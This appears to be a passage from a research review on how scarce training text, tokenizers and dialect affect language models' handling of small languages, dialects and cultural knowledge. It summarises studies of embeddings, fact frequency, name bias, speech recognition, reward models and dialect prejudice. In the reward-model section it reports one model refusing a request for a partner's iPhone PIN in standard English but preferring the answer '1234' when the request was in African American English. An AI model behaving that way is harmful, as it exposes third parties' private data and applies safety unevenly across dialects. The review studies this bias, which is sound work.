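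Lazić and colleagues observed the same effect with a more common training method, in small models trained on logic puzzles that left out 100 of the models' tokens. The models then had trouble telling those tokens apart when puzzles used them as variable names. The effect also appears in Google's Gemma 3 models, which include 99 unused tokens for developers to assign later. The vectors for these tokens are so similar that they make a poor starting point for further training.

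For small languages, the more relevant case is a token that appears only rarely. The added Tamil tokens may be an example, since Meister and colleagues suspect their model had too little text to learn them. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) reports that BERT-like models group embeddings by frequency, and that the embeddings of rare tokens carry little meaning. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) describes a related problem in which embeddings become more alike overall, which makes it harder for the model to learn how tokens relate in meaning. Rare tokens thus seem to become less distinct, but no one appears to have observed a sharp threshold for them like the one for images.

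Frequency only partly determines the vectors. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) divides what a model learns into two components. One reflects how often each word follows each context, and the other reflects only which words ever follow it. The second component becomes dominant as training continues, and it gives contexts that allow the same next words the same representation, however common those contexts are. If this holds beyond the synthetic and small datasets in the study, a rare context can eventually be represented much like a common one that allows the same next words. But in a small collection of text, a context will not appear with every word that could follow it, so scarcity can still distort this component.

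### How often a fact must appear

Facts have internal representations too. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied when these take a particularly simple form. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", many layers of computation lie between its representation of the musician, $s$, and its representation of the answer, $o$. For some kinds of fact, a single formula closely approximates all of that computation:

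$$o \approx Ws + b$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every musician, so the same formula maps Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar. Researchers call this a *linear representation* of the relation between musicians and instruments.

Merullo and colleagues estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples of each relation and tested them with two measures. *Faithfulness* is how often the formula predicts the same word as the full model. *Causality* is how often editing the representation of Miles Davis with the formula makes the model answer "guitar". They relied mainly on causality because a model early in training may predict the same word for everything, which makes high faithfulness easy to achieve.

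They then counted how often the two parts of each fact, such as "France" and "Paris", occurred in the same stretch of training text. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, they could do this at eight points during training. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with these joint counts, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. It was consistently above 0.9 for relations whose pairs had occurred together, on average, more than about this many times:

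| Model | Parameters | Joint occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,000 |

Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to be sure. Nobody varied the frequencies experimentally, and common relations may be simpler than rare ones. Following the same relation through training partly addresses this, because its content stays the same while the number of examples rises. The thresholds held both early and late in training, so they do not just reflect how long a model had trained.

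A model can answer correctly about a fact without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, although causality was only 44% and each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The thresholds therefore indicate how often a pair must appear before a linear representation tends to form, not how often it must appear for the model to answer correctly.

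Even so, they suggest how much might be missing from a small language's training text. OLMo's training text has about 2 trillion tokens, while the collection that Longpre and colleagues used has 770 million tokens of Swahili. At the same rate, a pair of names that occurs together 1,000 times in OLMo's text would occur together less than once in the Swahili text. A model would have to rely on transfer from other languages for most facts, and perhaps also for customs known mainly to one small community.

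Linearity can also be used to estimate frequency, which could help when developers do not disclose their training data. Merullo and colleagues used measures of linearity from OLMo to estimate how often the objects of facts occurred in GPT-J's training text. The estimates were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for estimates based on the model's probabilities. But they were worst for some of the rare relations, where they would be most useful. The estimate for the constellation Boötes was 974,550 occurrences, and the true figure was 2,817.

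### First names and three overlapping causes

First names show how hard it is to tell the effect of frequency apart from other causes. Many questions should get the same answer whether a person is called Nancy or Nichelle. If the answer changes, the model may be responding to the race or gender people associate with the name, how common the name is, or how the tokenizer splits it.

Common names, like other common words, tend to be single tokens. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, confirmed that White names and male names are the most likely to be single tokens in BERT. They counted how often 608 names appeared in two collections of text that BERT had trained on, and most single-token names were more frequent on average than names with several tokens. The number of letters probably matters too. Asian first names in their data averaged 4.4 letters and Black ones 6.5, which may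 be why Asian names were often single tokens in other models. Token length therefore depends on a name's frequency and spelling, and also on the tokenizer. "Nancy", for example, is one token in BERT but two in GPT-2.

An and Rudinger chose 686 names covering every combination of four racial or ethnic groups, two genders and lengths of one to three tokens, with up to 30 names per combination. They inserted each name into multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and measured how often the model chose wrong answers containing each of 736 words. With the name "Nichelle", for example, BERT chose 183 of 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent". Each name's profile consisted of its 736 rates.

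The researchers then checked whether a simple rule could tell from a profile which of two groups a name belonged to. If the model were fair, the rule would be right about 50% of the time.

| What differed | What was equal | Result for BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Gender and token length | Almost perfect separation in nearly all comparisons |
| Gender | Race or ethnicity and token length | Clear separation in most comparisons, but none for single-token Asian names |
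| Token length | Race or ethnicity and gender | Almost perfect separation in nearly all comparisons |
| Frequency | Nothing | Weak grouping by frequency |

Demographic group and token length each have an independent effect in BERT. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker. Since token length has an effect within the same group, this design artefact explains part of the difference between names.

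An and Rudinger did not compare names of equal frequency, so their experiment cannot show how much of the remaining difference is due to scarcity. Two single-token names, one typically Black and one typically White, could still differ greatly in frequency. They could also be equally frequent but appear in different kinds of stories, in which case the content of the text would cause the difference. Separating these explanations would require matching names on frequency as well as token length, or training new models on text with the names swapped.

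To reduce the bias, An and Rudinger trained BERT further on questions in which names from every group and token length were equally common, but the groups could still be told apart by their profiles. They concluded that most of the bias came from pretraining.

### Whether separately trained models converge

A small language would need less text of its own if a model represented its sentences in much the same way as their English translations. Developers often add translated sentence pairs to the training text to encourage this, but many small languages have few translations. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested whether similar representations could arise in models that were each trained on only one language. They compared the Goldfish models for nine languages.

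Because two such models arrange their dimensions differently, researchers can compare them by checking whether sentences that are close together in one model have translations that are close together in the other. On the measure Zhou and colleagues used, 1 means the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and scale. The average across 36 language pairs was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the researchers matched sentences with the wrong translations. Similarity was higher for languages with similar grammar, such as English and German (0.82), than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64).

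They then used about 4,000 translated sentences per language pair to find a rotation from one model's vectors to the other's. After the rotation, the nearest vector in the other language belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, up from 0.2%.

The rotation also preserved factual information about countries. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's representation of a country, rotated it and inserted it into the German model in place of another country. This made the inserted country's capital a more likely answer in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for a representation from the German model itself and about half for random numbers. For five target languages, including Japanese and Chinese, the rotated representation succeeded in 66–85% of cases. This is a fairly lenient test, because the capital's probability only had to rise, and the researchers chose the layers where the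 method worked best.

The models grew steadily more alike as their training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, so weak similarity between the models of a small language and English may be largely due to scarce text. Models of Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic were also far more similar to the English model than chance would predict. But these models were trained on 1,000 megabytes each, so the result shows that models of such languages can converge with English when text is plentiful, not that they do when it is scarce.

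### Whether translations help

In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) tested the value of translated pairs directly. They trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 80% English and 20% Finnish. Translated pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. For all four models, 5% of the text came from the same translation collections, whether or not the sentences were paired, so a difference in subject matter could not explain the results.

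By the end of training, the share of translated pairs had made almost no difference to how closely the representations of English and Finnish sentences corresponded. On a measure of this correspondence, all the models peaked at about 0.7 in their middle layers, far above an untrained model. Models with translated pairs had somewhat fewer units that responded mainly to one language. By one strict criterion, they had 398 to 437 units specific to Finnish, compared with 496 in the model without pairs. But such units became more common in every model as training went on, so they may not reliably indicate poor sharing between the languages.

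Translations did seem to help early in training. When Leino and Tiedemann steered the models to continue English stories in Finnish, the model with 5% translated pairs lost the least coherence during the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps. By step 20,000, it had processed roughly 8 billion tokens of Finnish, more than ten times the Swahili in Longpre and colleagues' collection. A language with as little text as Swahili might never get past the stage at which translations help. The comparison is loose, though, because the whole model is also least developed early in training.

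The two studies suggest that a language with plenty of ordinary text does not need translations to share representations with English. Whether this also holds for a language with very little text is unknown. The Finnish training text had 40 billion tokens, about half of them repeats, and web text may contain unlabelled translations. The similarity between separate models also appears only after researchers find the right rotation, which requires translated sentences. A model that learns both languages has to connect them during training, and the experiments with clones showed that a model can fail to share facts even between two copies of English. Small languages may therefore need special data to share facts, even if they do not need it to share the broad arrangement of meanings.

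## Dialects tested with the same content in two varieties

Models can also serve some speakers of a well-resourced language badly. Here researchers can keep the content of a test almost perfectly constant. In a *paired-input test*, they give a model two versions of the same sentence or question that differ only in dialect, and compare the results. "He's a pastor" and "He a pastor", for example, mean the same thing. The second is grammatical in African American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak and that often leaves out "is" in such sentences. (Some researchers call it African American Language or African American Vernacular English.)

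Both versions have the same content and the same right answer, so a difference in score cannot come from a harder question, as it may have in the Norwegian quizzes. But the test does not control how often each variety appeared in the training data, so it measures the whole gap in the earlier equation without separating scarcity from structure. To separate them, researchers have to change the training data or invent a dialect that cannot have appeared in it.

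### Speech recognition

One well-known test of this kind concerns speech. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran recorded interviews through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used 2,141 clips of 73 Black speakers and as many clips of 42 White speakers, and matched the two sets by age, gender and length of clip. They scored each transcript by its *word error rate*:

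$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{substituted words} + \text{missing words} + \text{added words}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

The average was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers.

Such a system combines an acoustic model, which learns from audio how words sound, with a language model. Either could have caused the gap, and people in the interviews talked about different things. Koenecke and colleagues therefore looked for phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a White speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said. They found 206. These are the error rates:

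| System | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The systems made about twice as many errors on Black speakers even when the words were identical, so they must have had trouble with pronunciation, rhythm or pitch. The phrases cannot show whether wording matters too, because phrases that both groups used are unlikely to contain grammar that only one group uses.

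To test wording, Koenecke and colleagues ran public language models on the human transcripts, since the companies' own models were not available. GPT-2's perplexity was lower for the Black speakers (45 against 55), probably in part because they used fewer distinct words. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap. But the grammar did raise perplexity in paired sentences, from 67 for "he's a pastor" to 305 for "he a pastor". The comparison of whole interviews hid this effect because the interviews also differed in other ways.

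Koenecke and colleagues think the likely cause is too little audio from Black speakers in the training data, but they did not test this by retraining a system. Errors rose with the number of dialect features per word. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few of these features, their error rate was close to the White speakers' rate. Scarce training data could explain this pattern, but so could a dialect that is harder to recognise. Region could also contribute, because all the White speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers lived in the East.

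Those five systems are now outdated, but more recent paired tests on text show that language models still predict some dialects less well. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open-weight models 260 sentences in four varieties. Average perplexity was 71 for standard American English, 243 for African American English, 195 for Nigerian Pidgin and only 46 for Nigerian Standard English, a formal variety. Perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harder the sentences were.

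### Dialects made by rule

Collecting human-written pairs takes a lot of work, so researchers also generate them. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) presents a program with 189 rules that turn standard American English into any of 50 English dialects. One rule drops a verb ending, so "He speaks English" becomes "He speak English". The rules come from a database in which linguists have recorded how common each feature is in each dialect. The program applies a dialect's obligatory features every time, its rare features 30% of the time, and those in between 60% of the time. Native speakers checked 92 of the rules and accepted more than 81% of each rule's changes.

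The rules are meant to preserve meaning, so they can convert any test whose answers are already known. Ziems and colleagues converted the questions of a reading test and left the passages in standard English. RoBERTa, an older model, scored 81.8 out of 100 when the questions were in standard English, 76.6 in African American English and 68.8 in Singapore English. Its score hardly changed in Chicano English, which differs less from the standard.

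### Loss plotted against distance

Multi-VALUE changes grammar and mostly leaves vocabulary alone. *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation* (Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky, 2024) instead invents dialects of seven languages by altering the sounds (through the spelling), word endings and words, each by an adjustable amount, while keeping the word order. No model can have seen these dialects in training, so exposure is zero at every distance from the standard.

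One alteration turned the Spanish "Cualquier persona que esté programando un viaje" ("Any person planning a trip") into "Cualqeyer persona cue esté programendo un viajo". BLOOMZ, an older multilingual model, translated both versions into the same English. Bafna and colleagues measured its loss as

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{score on the standard} - \text{score on the altered version}}{\text{score on the standard} - \text{score from guessing}}$$

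A loss of 100% means the model does no better than guessing. On average, the loss grew roughly linearly as each kind of change increased. Replacing content words, such as nouns, hurt performance more than replacing function words, such as "the". Altering all the common word endings caused a loss of only 50–70%, so the model must have got much of the meaning from the stems.

The loss also depended on the model's proficiency in the standard language. BLOOMZ, which had trained heavily on French and Spanish, lost less performance when those languages were altered than when German, Arabic, Indonesian or Hindi were. Training on more text in a standard language may therefore improve performance on its dialects too, although the language's structure could also matter. Performance in German, for instance, fell most with changes to content words, perhaps because its long compounds carry more information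 per word.

Bafna and colleagues then used dictionaries and translations to place real relatives of these languages, such as Awadhi, Occitan and Tunisian Arabic, on the same plots. Most followed the trend, but several lost less performance than an invented dialect with equally distant vocabulary. The team attributes this to words that BLOOMZ had learned from other languages and to traces of the supposedly unseen dialects in its training text. If they are right, the difference between the real and the invented dialect shows how much a little exposure helps. BLOOMZ even did better on Galician than on Spanish, which suggests that its training data included Galician text or the test itself. These results come from a single model, and the estimated distances are rough.

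### Adding dialect text to training

Ziems and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the reading task twice, once with standard questions and once with the same questions in the test dialect, so the amount of task data was equal. The last column shows how much of the gap to the standard score of 81.8 the dialect training closed.

| Test questions | Standard training | Dialect training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
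| Appalachian English | 79.1 | 81.8 | 100% |
| African American English | 76.6 | 81.1 | 87% |
| Singapore English | 68.8 | 80.2 | 88% |
| Indian English | 76.1 | 80.3 | 74% |
| Indian English, checked by speakers | 77.7 | 80.5 | 68% |

Most of the gap disappeared after the model was trained on the dialect. The last row is the most informative because speakers of Indian English had corrected its questions, about a third of which had contained errors. The corrected questions still resemble the program's output, though, which gives an advantage to a model trained on that output. The remaining gap is not necessarily intrinsic, since RoBERTa's pretraining text stayed the same.

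In *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, Han (2026) compared real and rule-made dialect text, using a recent Qwen model and dialects from five regions of Korea. In one task, the model turned dialect sentences into standard Korean and was scored on how much its output overlapped with a human version.

| Added training text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.7 |
| 8,600 rule-made examples | 69.6 |
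| 26,600 rule-made examples | 69.5 |
| 8,600 real examples | 80.1 |

Rule-made text gave about 64% of the gain from real text, and tripling the number of rule-made examples did not help. The extra examples seem to have contained nothing new for the model to learn, so for this task the kind of text mattered more than the amount. Some of the gain in every row probably comes from the examples showing the model what sort of answer to give. Han did not measure a gap to standard Korean, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of such a gap would close.

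### What the web holds

Real dialect text is rare on the web. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to search 12 public pretraining collections for African American English. The classifier flagged between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in most collections, but only 0.0009% in one collection of educational text.

Three native speakers read a sample of the flagged texts from C4, a widely used web collection, and found features of African American English in fewer than half of them. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The readers judged 51% of the C4 texts with such features unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem human-written, and others were posts in which companies imitated the dialect to sell something. At least 12% of the flagged documents overlapped with hip-hop lyrics,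 which differ from everyday speech. The readers also marked about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but they did not agree on which ones.

Document counts therefore overstate how much a model can learn about the way people actually speak. Collecting more text from the same sources would also add more imitations and lyrics.

Developers' choices make the dialect even rarer in training data. They usually filter web text before training to remove what looks toxic or poorly written. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on web documents in African American and mainstream English, and 13 were more likely to remove the African American English. The documents were not matched for content, so some filters may have reacted to the topics or the swearing rather than the dialect. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than tweets and lyrics, but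 few such transcripts exist online. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

### Reward models

Post-training can also disadvantage a dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then rewrote the prompts and answers in African American English, using ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules that imitate pronunciation. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on the rewritten versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model rightly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred the answer "1234" when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?".

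Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that 17 models gave to the same text in both varieties. With rule-generated text, all 17 scored mainstream English higher, and most of the differences were large. With 2,365 human-written pairs, only six models scored mainstream English higher, while nine scored African American English higher and two showed no significant difference.

The human-written pairs do not refute the first result, because they are mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models are not built to judge. But the rule-generated text may have scored badly because it was odd rather than because it was African American English. A test could make the same number of changes in a way that matches no dialect. If scores fell just as much, the models would be reacting to unusual text in general.

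Scarcity is a plausible cause of the lower accuracy, since Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the data used to train reward models. They did not test this by adding more African American English to that data.

The reward models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English when the prompts were in African American English, again using text generated by rules. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

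### Whether rule-made dialects are caricatures

People vary how much dialect they use depending on whom they are talking to, but a program applies its rules at fixed rates. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that their text contains more dialect features than some speakers would use. That would explain why RoBERTa scored lower on rule-made Indian English than on the version that speakers had corrected. The spelling rules in the reward-model study have a similar weakness. According to Mire and colleagues, earlier raters gave the rules' output 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.0 for naturalness. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), the instructions for human raters list mockery and piled-up dialect features as examples of unnatural text.

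Ziems and colleagues defend their method by noting that every kind of training that raised scores on rule-made questions also raised scores on the corrected ones. Rule-made tests can therefore show which of two models performs better on a dialect, even if they exaggerate the gap. The density of dialect features can also be reduced, as in *DialectLLM* (2026), which instructs a language model to apply the rules but skip any that would sound unnatural. Human-written text is also an imperfect standard. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American raters tended to disagree that human-written tweets in African American English sounded like something a Black American would say.

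A more serious problem arises when the training text and the test share the same rules. Two of Han's measures count words from a list of regional expressions, and the rules used the same list to produce the training text. On one of these measures, rule-made text gave 119% of the gain from real text. When Han withheld a fifth of the expressions from the rules and scored the model only on those, the share of the gain on the other measure fell from 92% to 8%. The model had learned to produce the expressions the rules used but few others. Scores that compared the model's answers with human ones did not fall.

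Some of the gap that Ziems and colleagues closed may be of this kind, because they used the same program to write the training and test questions. The 68% result for corrected Indian English is less exposed to this problem than those in the other rows.

### Stereotypes without misunderstanding

A model can also process a dialect well and still associate its speakers with bad traits. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (published in *Nature* as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*), using a method from research on human attitudes. They gave models the same message in African American English or standard English, in a prompt such as "A person who says … is", and compared the probabilities the models assigned to different adjectives.

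The models tested included GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*. Gupta reports in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* that the models used words like "brilliant" and "intelligent" when a prompt mentioned Black people, but words like "aggressive" and "ignorant" when it contained Black dialect without mentioning them.

Abdullah and Orji note in their summary of the study that larger models were no less prejudiced. Training on human feedback improved what the models wrote about Black people but did not change their associations with the dialect, so the difference between the two grew.

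More data of the same kind may not fix this. A model has to recognise a dialect before it can associate a stereotype with it, and extra text may only make it better at recognising the dialect. If the text mocks the dialect, as some of the C4 documents seem to, more of it could strengthen the stereotype. Abdullah and Orji report that in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), native speakers of several English varieties found that GPT-4 understood them better than GPT-3.5 did but stereotyped them more. Such a bias counts as structural in the earlier equation, although it comes from what people have written, not from the grammar.

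Abdullah and Orji repeated the test in 2026 with adjectives about tenants, neighbours and roommates. On average, the ten models they tested were about 17% more likely to assign a negative adjective after African American English than after standard English, and about 13% more likely after Nigerian Pidgin. These effects are small, only modestly larger than those of trivial changes such as replacing "likes red" with "likes blue". But nearly all the models showed them, and the adjectives differed by dialect. For neighbours, the largest increase was in "shady" after African American English and in "foreign" after Nigerian Pidgin.

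Unfamiliarity may still play a part. Varieties with higher perplexity received more negative adjectives, with a correlation of 0.92. The published averages reproduce this figure only if standard English counts as a fourth variety with a score of zero, and a correlation across four points must reach 0.95 to be statistically significant. The roommate results offer a better clue. Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely, by almost the same amount. A stereotype would raise one and lower the other, so part of the effect seems to come from unfamiliarity, which more training text might reduce. The Pidgin sentences came from a language model, although two native speakers checked them.

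In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models, all well behind today's best, to rate tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The bias against African American English was much stronger when a model saw both versions of a tweet together, as it might when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialect increased the bias further, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues had found.

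Kondapally and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias without adding more ordinary dialect text. They trained Llama 3.1 to give the African American version of each tweet the same rating it had given the standard version. This reduced the bias for several traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared the two versions side by side.

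## Cultural knowledge traced back to training text

Unlike a dialect test, a test of cultural knowledge can't keep the meaning of a question constant, because a question about Moroccan towns has no exact French equivalent. Researchers therefore often use *corpus tracing*, the last of the four research designs. They count how often a dish or town appears in the training text and check how well that count predicts a model's answers. Success on common items and failure on rare ones would suggest a scarcity effect, while failure on items that appear millions of times would suggest another cause.

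The method needs searchable training text, which few developers release, so many researchers count occurrences in a public web collection instead. It also suits factual knowledge better than other abilities. *Generalization V.s. Memorization* (Wang et al., 2025) found that larger models relied more on memorised text only when answering factual questions, while in translation and reasoning they produced more novel text.

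### The same names in Arabic and English

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, collected 58,086 names from Arab and Western culture, each in both Arabic and English. The names cover places, people, authors, food, drinks, sports clubs and religious sites. The researchers also gathered 367 passages in which such names could appear, mostly from Arabic social media, and translated them into English. This let them vary culture and language separately.

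In one test, a model read a passage and had to pick out the name. These are the results for Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model, in percent correct:

| Kind of name | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
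| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |
| Authors | 92.6 | 90.3 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

The model did better on Western places than on Arab ones, by 14.9 points in Arabic but only 1.3 in English. It found Western places in the same Arabic passages, so general weakness in Arabic cannot explain the difference. It also found the Arab places in English, so ignorance of the Arab world cannot explain it either. About 13.6 points of the gap therefore come from the way Arab place names appear in Arabic text. However, the model did better on Arab drinks and authors than on Western ones in Arabic.

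In a second test, the researchers used passages with a gap that only an Arab name could sensibly fill and measured how often a model gave a Western name a higher probability than an Arab one. Models made this mistake less often in English than in Arabic for nearly every kind of name. For people and places, the rate in English was between 15% and 30%. Models did poorly on food and drink in both languages.

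### Why very common names fail

Naous and Xu then counted the names in mC4, a public web collection. Models did best on names that occurred roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. They did worse on many names with fewer than ten occurrences, as expected if scarce data hurts performance. But they also did worse on names with more than a million occurrences, and the drop was much steeper in Arabic than in English.

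Many of these very common names are also ordinary Arabic words. "Makloube" is a dish, but the word also means "flipped". In one example, a model failed to find the dish in an Arabic passage. It succeeded in the English translation, where "Makloube" can only be a name. It also succeeded in Arabic when the passage mentioned lasagna instead, because the Arabic word for lasagna has no second meaning. English has ambiguous names too, but capital letters usually distinguish "Mark" from "mark", and Arabic has no capitals.

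To test this explanation, Naous and Xu took the 100 most frequent place names in each Arab country and used a dictionary to check which were also ordinary words. Most models got close to 90% of the unambiguous names right, but even models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% on the ambiguous ones. Llama 3.3 did best on the Comoros, where place names come from the Comorian language and few are Arabic words. In countries where many place names are ordinary words, its accuracy was only 40% to 60%. This is the strongest evidence in the study because it compares Arab names with each other rather than with Western ones.

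Words from other languages cause similar confusion. Farsi, Urdu and several other languages use the Arabic script, and the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane looks like the Farsi word for "weight". Models did worse on Arab places and foods whose names occurred often in text in those languages. First names were less affected, perhaps because many of them are also first names in those languages.

The tokenizer probably adds to the problem. Since common words tend to be single tokens, the dish and the adjective "flipped" start with the same embedding, and the model has to tell them apart from context. Models did worse on one-token names, especially ambiguous ones, than on names split into several tokens. On one-token names, models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did better than models with very large ones. But those models also differed in other ways, and Naous and Xu did not retrain any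 of them with a different tokenizer.

The count partly explains the surprising result, because it records spellings rather than meanings. A word that appears a million times might refer to a town in only a few thousand of them, so the model may have read less about the town than the count implies. But more Arabic text of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity, because it would add ordinary uses of the word as fast as mentions of the town. For a model that learns only from text, this ambiguity is an intrinsic difficulty of written Arabic, while the shared token results from how the system was designed. Accuracy on both kinds of name rose with model size, so current systems may have less trouble with them.

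Counting how often facts appear in training text can also underestimate what a model knows. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) used frequency to predict which facts a model would know, but the model also knew many facts it was predicted not to know, especially in languages with non-Latin scripts. The researchers think the model learned these facts in English and transferred them, a source that a count in one language misses.

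### Memorised and generic associations

Models also have to recall cultural items that the prompt doesn't name. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, asked OLMo-7B to complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat". They collected 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing for each of 110 cultures, and used another language model to extract the items. Because OLMo's training text is public, they could then trace each association through it.

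They first looked for documents that could have taught the model to link an item to a culture. The item and the culture had to appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text that OLMo reads at once. The document also had to mention that culture at least as often as all others combined. If it fell short of this but mentioned the culture at least half as often as the others, it still counted when the culture and the item were within two sentences of each other. The researchers then calculated

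$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{documents that link the item to the culture}}{\text{all documents that mention the item}}$$

They called an item *memorised* for a culture if its score there was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for all the cultures for which OLMo had produced it. Items that OLMo produced for at least half of the 110 cultures were generic. The table shows how often each type appeared in the answers:

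| Type of association | Example | Food answers | Clothing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised for this culture | Miso soup for Japan | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Generic | Chicken, jeans | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Memorised for another culture | Kimono for Korea | 11% | 4% |
| Derived from other items | "Robe", from "kimono" | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The model had memorised far more items than these shares suggest, but it produced each of them rarely. Of the 2,370 different foods it mentioned, 46% were memorised for some culture, as were 26% of the 1,002 items of clothing. Almost every generic item of clothing was at least 1,000 times as common in the training text as the memorised ones, and Li and colleagues think this is why the model produced generic items instead.

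Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Thirteen cultures had no memorised food and 65 had no memorised clothing. In answers about food, the memorised share ranged from zero for Trinidad to 42% for Mexico. Items from well-documented cultures also tended to turn up in answers about other cultures.

The method itself produces some of this pattern. An item's scores depend only on how many documents link it to each culture, so cultures that appear in more documents have an advantage. If OLMo produced an item for exactly six or seven cultures, no score could reach the threshold of 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so the item could not count as memorised, however strong the link. The method also usually assigns an item that several cultures share to only one of them. For example, Li and colleagues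 count biryani as an Indian dish that the model carried over to Pakistan, although Pakistanis eat it too.

A generic answer also isn't necessarily a mistake. A Japanese neighbour is more likely to be wearing jeans than a yukata, a light cotton kimono. The low share of memorised clothing therefore shows how little the answers distinguish between cultures, but not how often they are wrong.

### Knowledge that models fail to use

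In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had six models write 540 stories set in India, and recruited 108 annotators with local knowledge, from 71 regions, to mark the errors in 14 languages. The annotators found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories. An earlier story, for example, described khakhra, a dry Gujarati snack, as a freshly cooked breakfast. Problems were more common in Indian languages with less digital text and in stories set on the edges of cities.

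The 88% figure covers seven kinds of problem. Some are cultural, such as clichés and inaccurate rituals, but others are grammatical mistakes and plot gaps. Bhagat and colleagues do not claim that 88% of the stories get India's culture seriously wrong.

Bhagat and colleagues then turned the marked errors into questions to test whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. The models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. The researchers conclude that most of the errors came from the models failing to apply knowledge they had. This is convincing for English, but in Indian languages the models got two in five questions wrong, so missing knowledge could explain more of the errors. A direct question also gives a model a cue that it lacks when writing a story.

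OLMo's answers about food suggest a similar problem, since the model had memorised many dishes that seldom appeared in them. More training text may do little to improve a model's stories if the text only repeats facts that the model has already memorised but does not use.

### The language of the question

The difference between English and Indian languages in *TALES* could reflect weaker language skills, less cultural knowledge in those languages, or both. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, showed why these are hard to separate. They wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health and business, with no reference to any culture, and gave them to five models in six languages. Another model consistently graded the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

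The language of the question also changed the content of the answers. Jain and Chopra translated all the answers into English and asked a model which of six cultures each one reflected. It assigned most of them to a culture associated with the original language. A question in Hindi thus tends to get a worse answer that also reflects Indian culture more. If a model does badly on a question about Indian weddings in Hindi, the language has affected both the quality of the answer and its cultural content.

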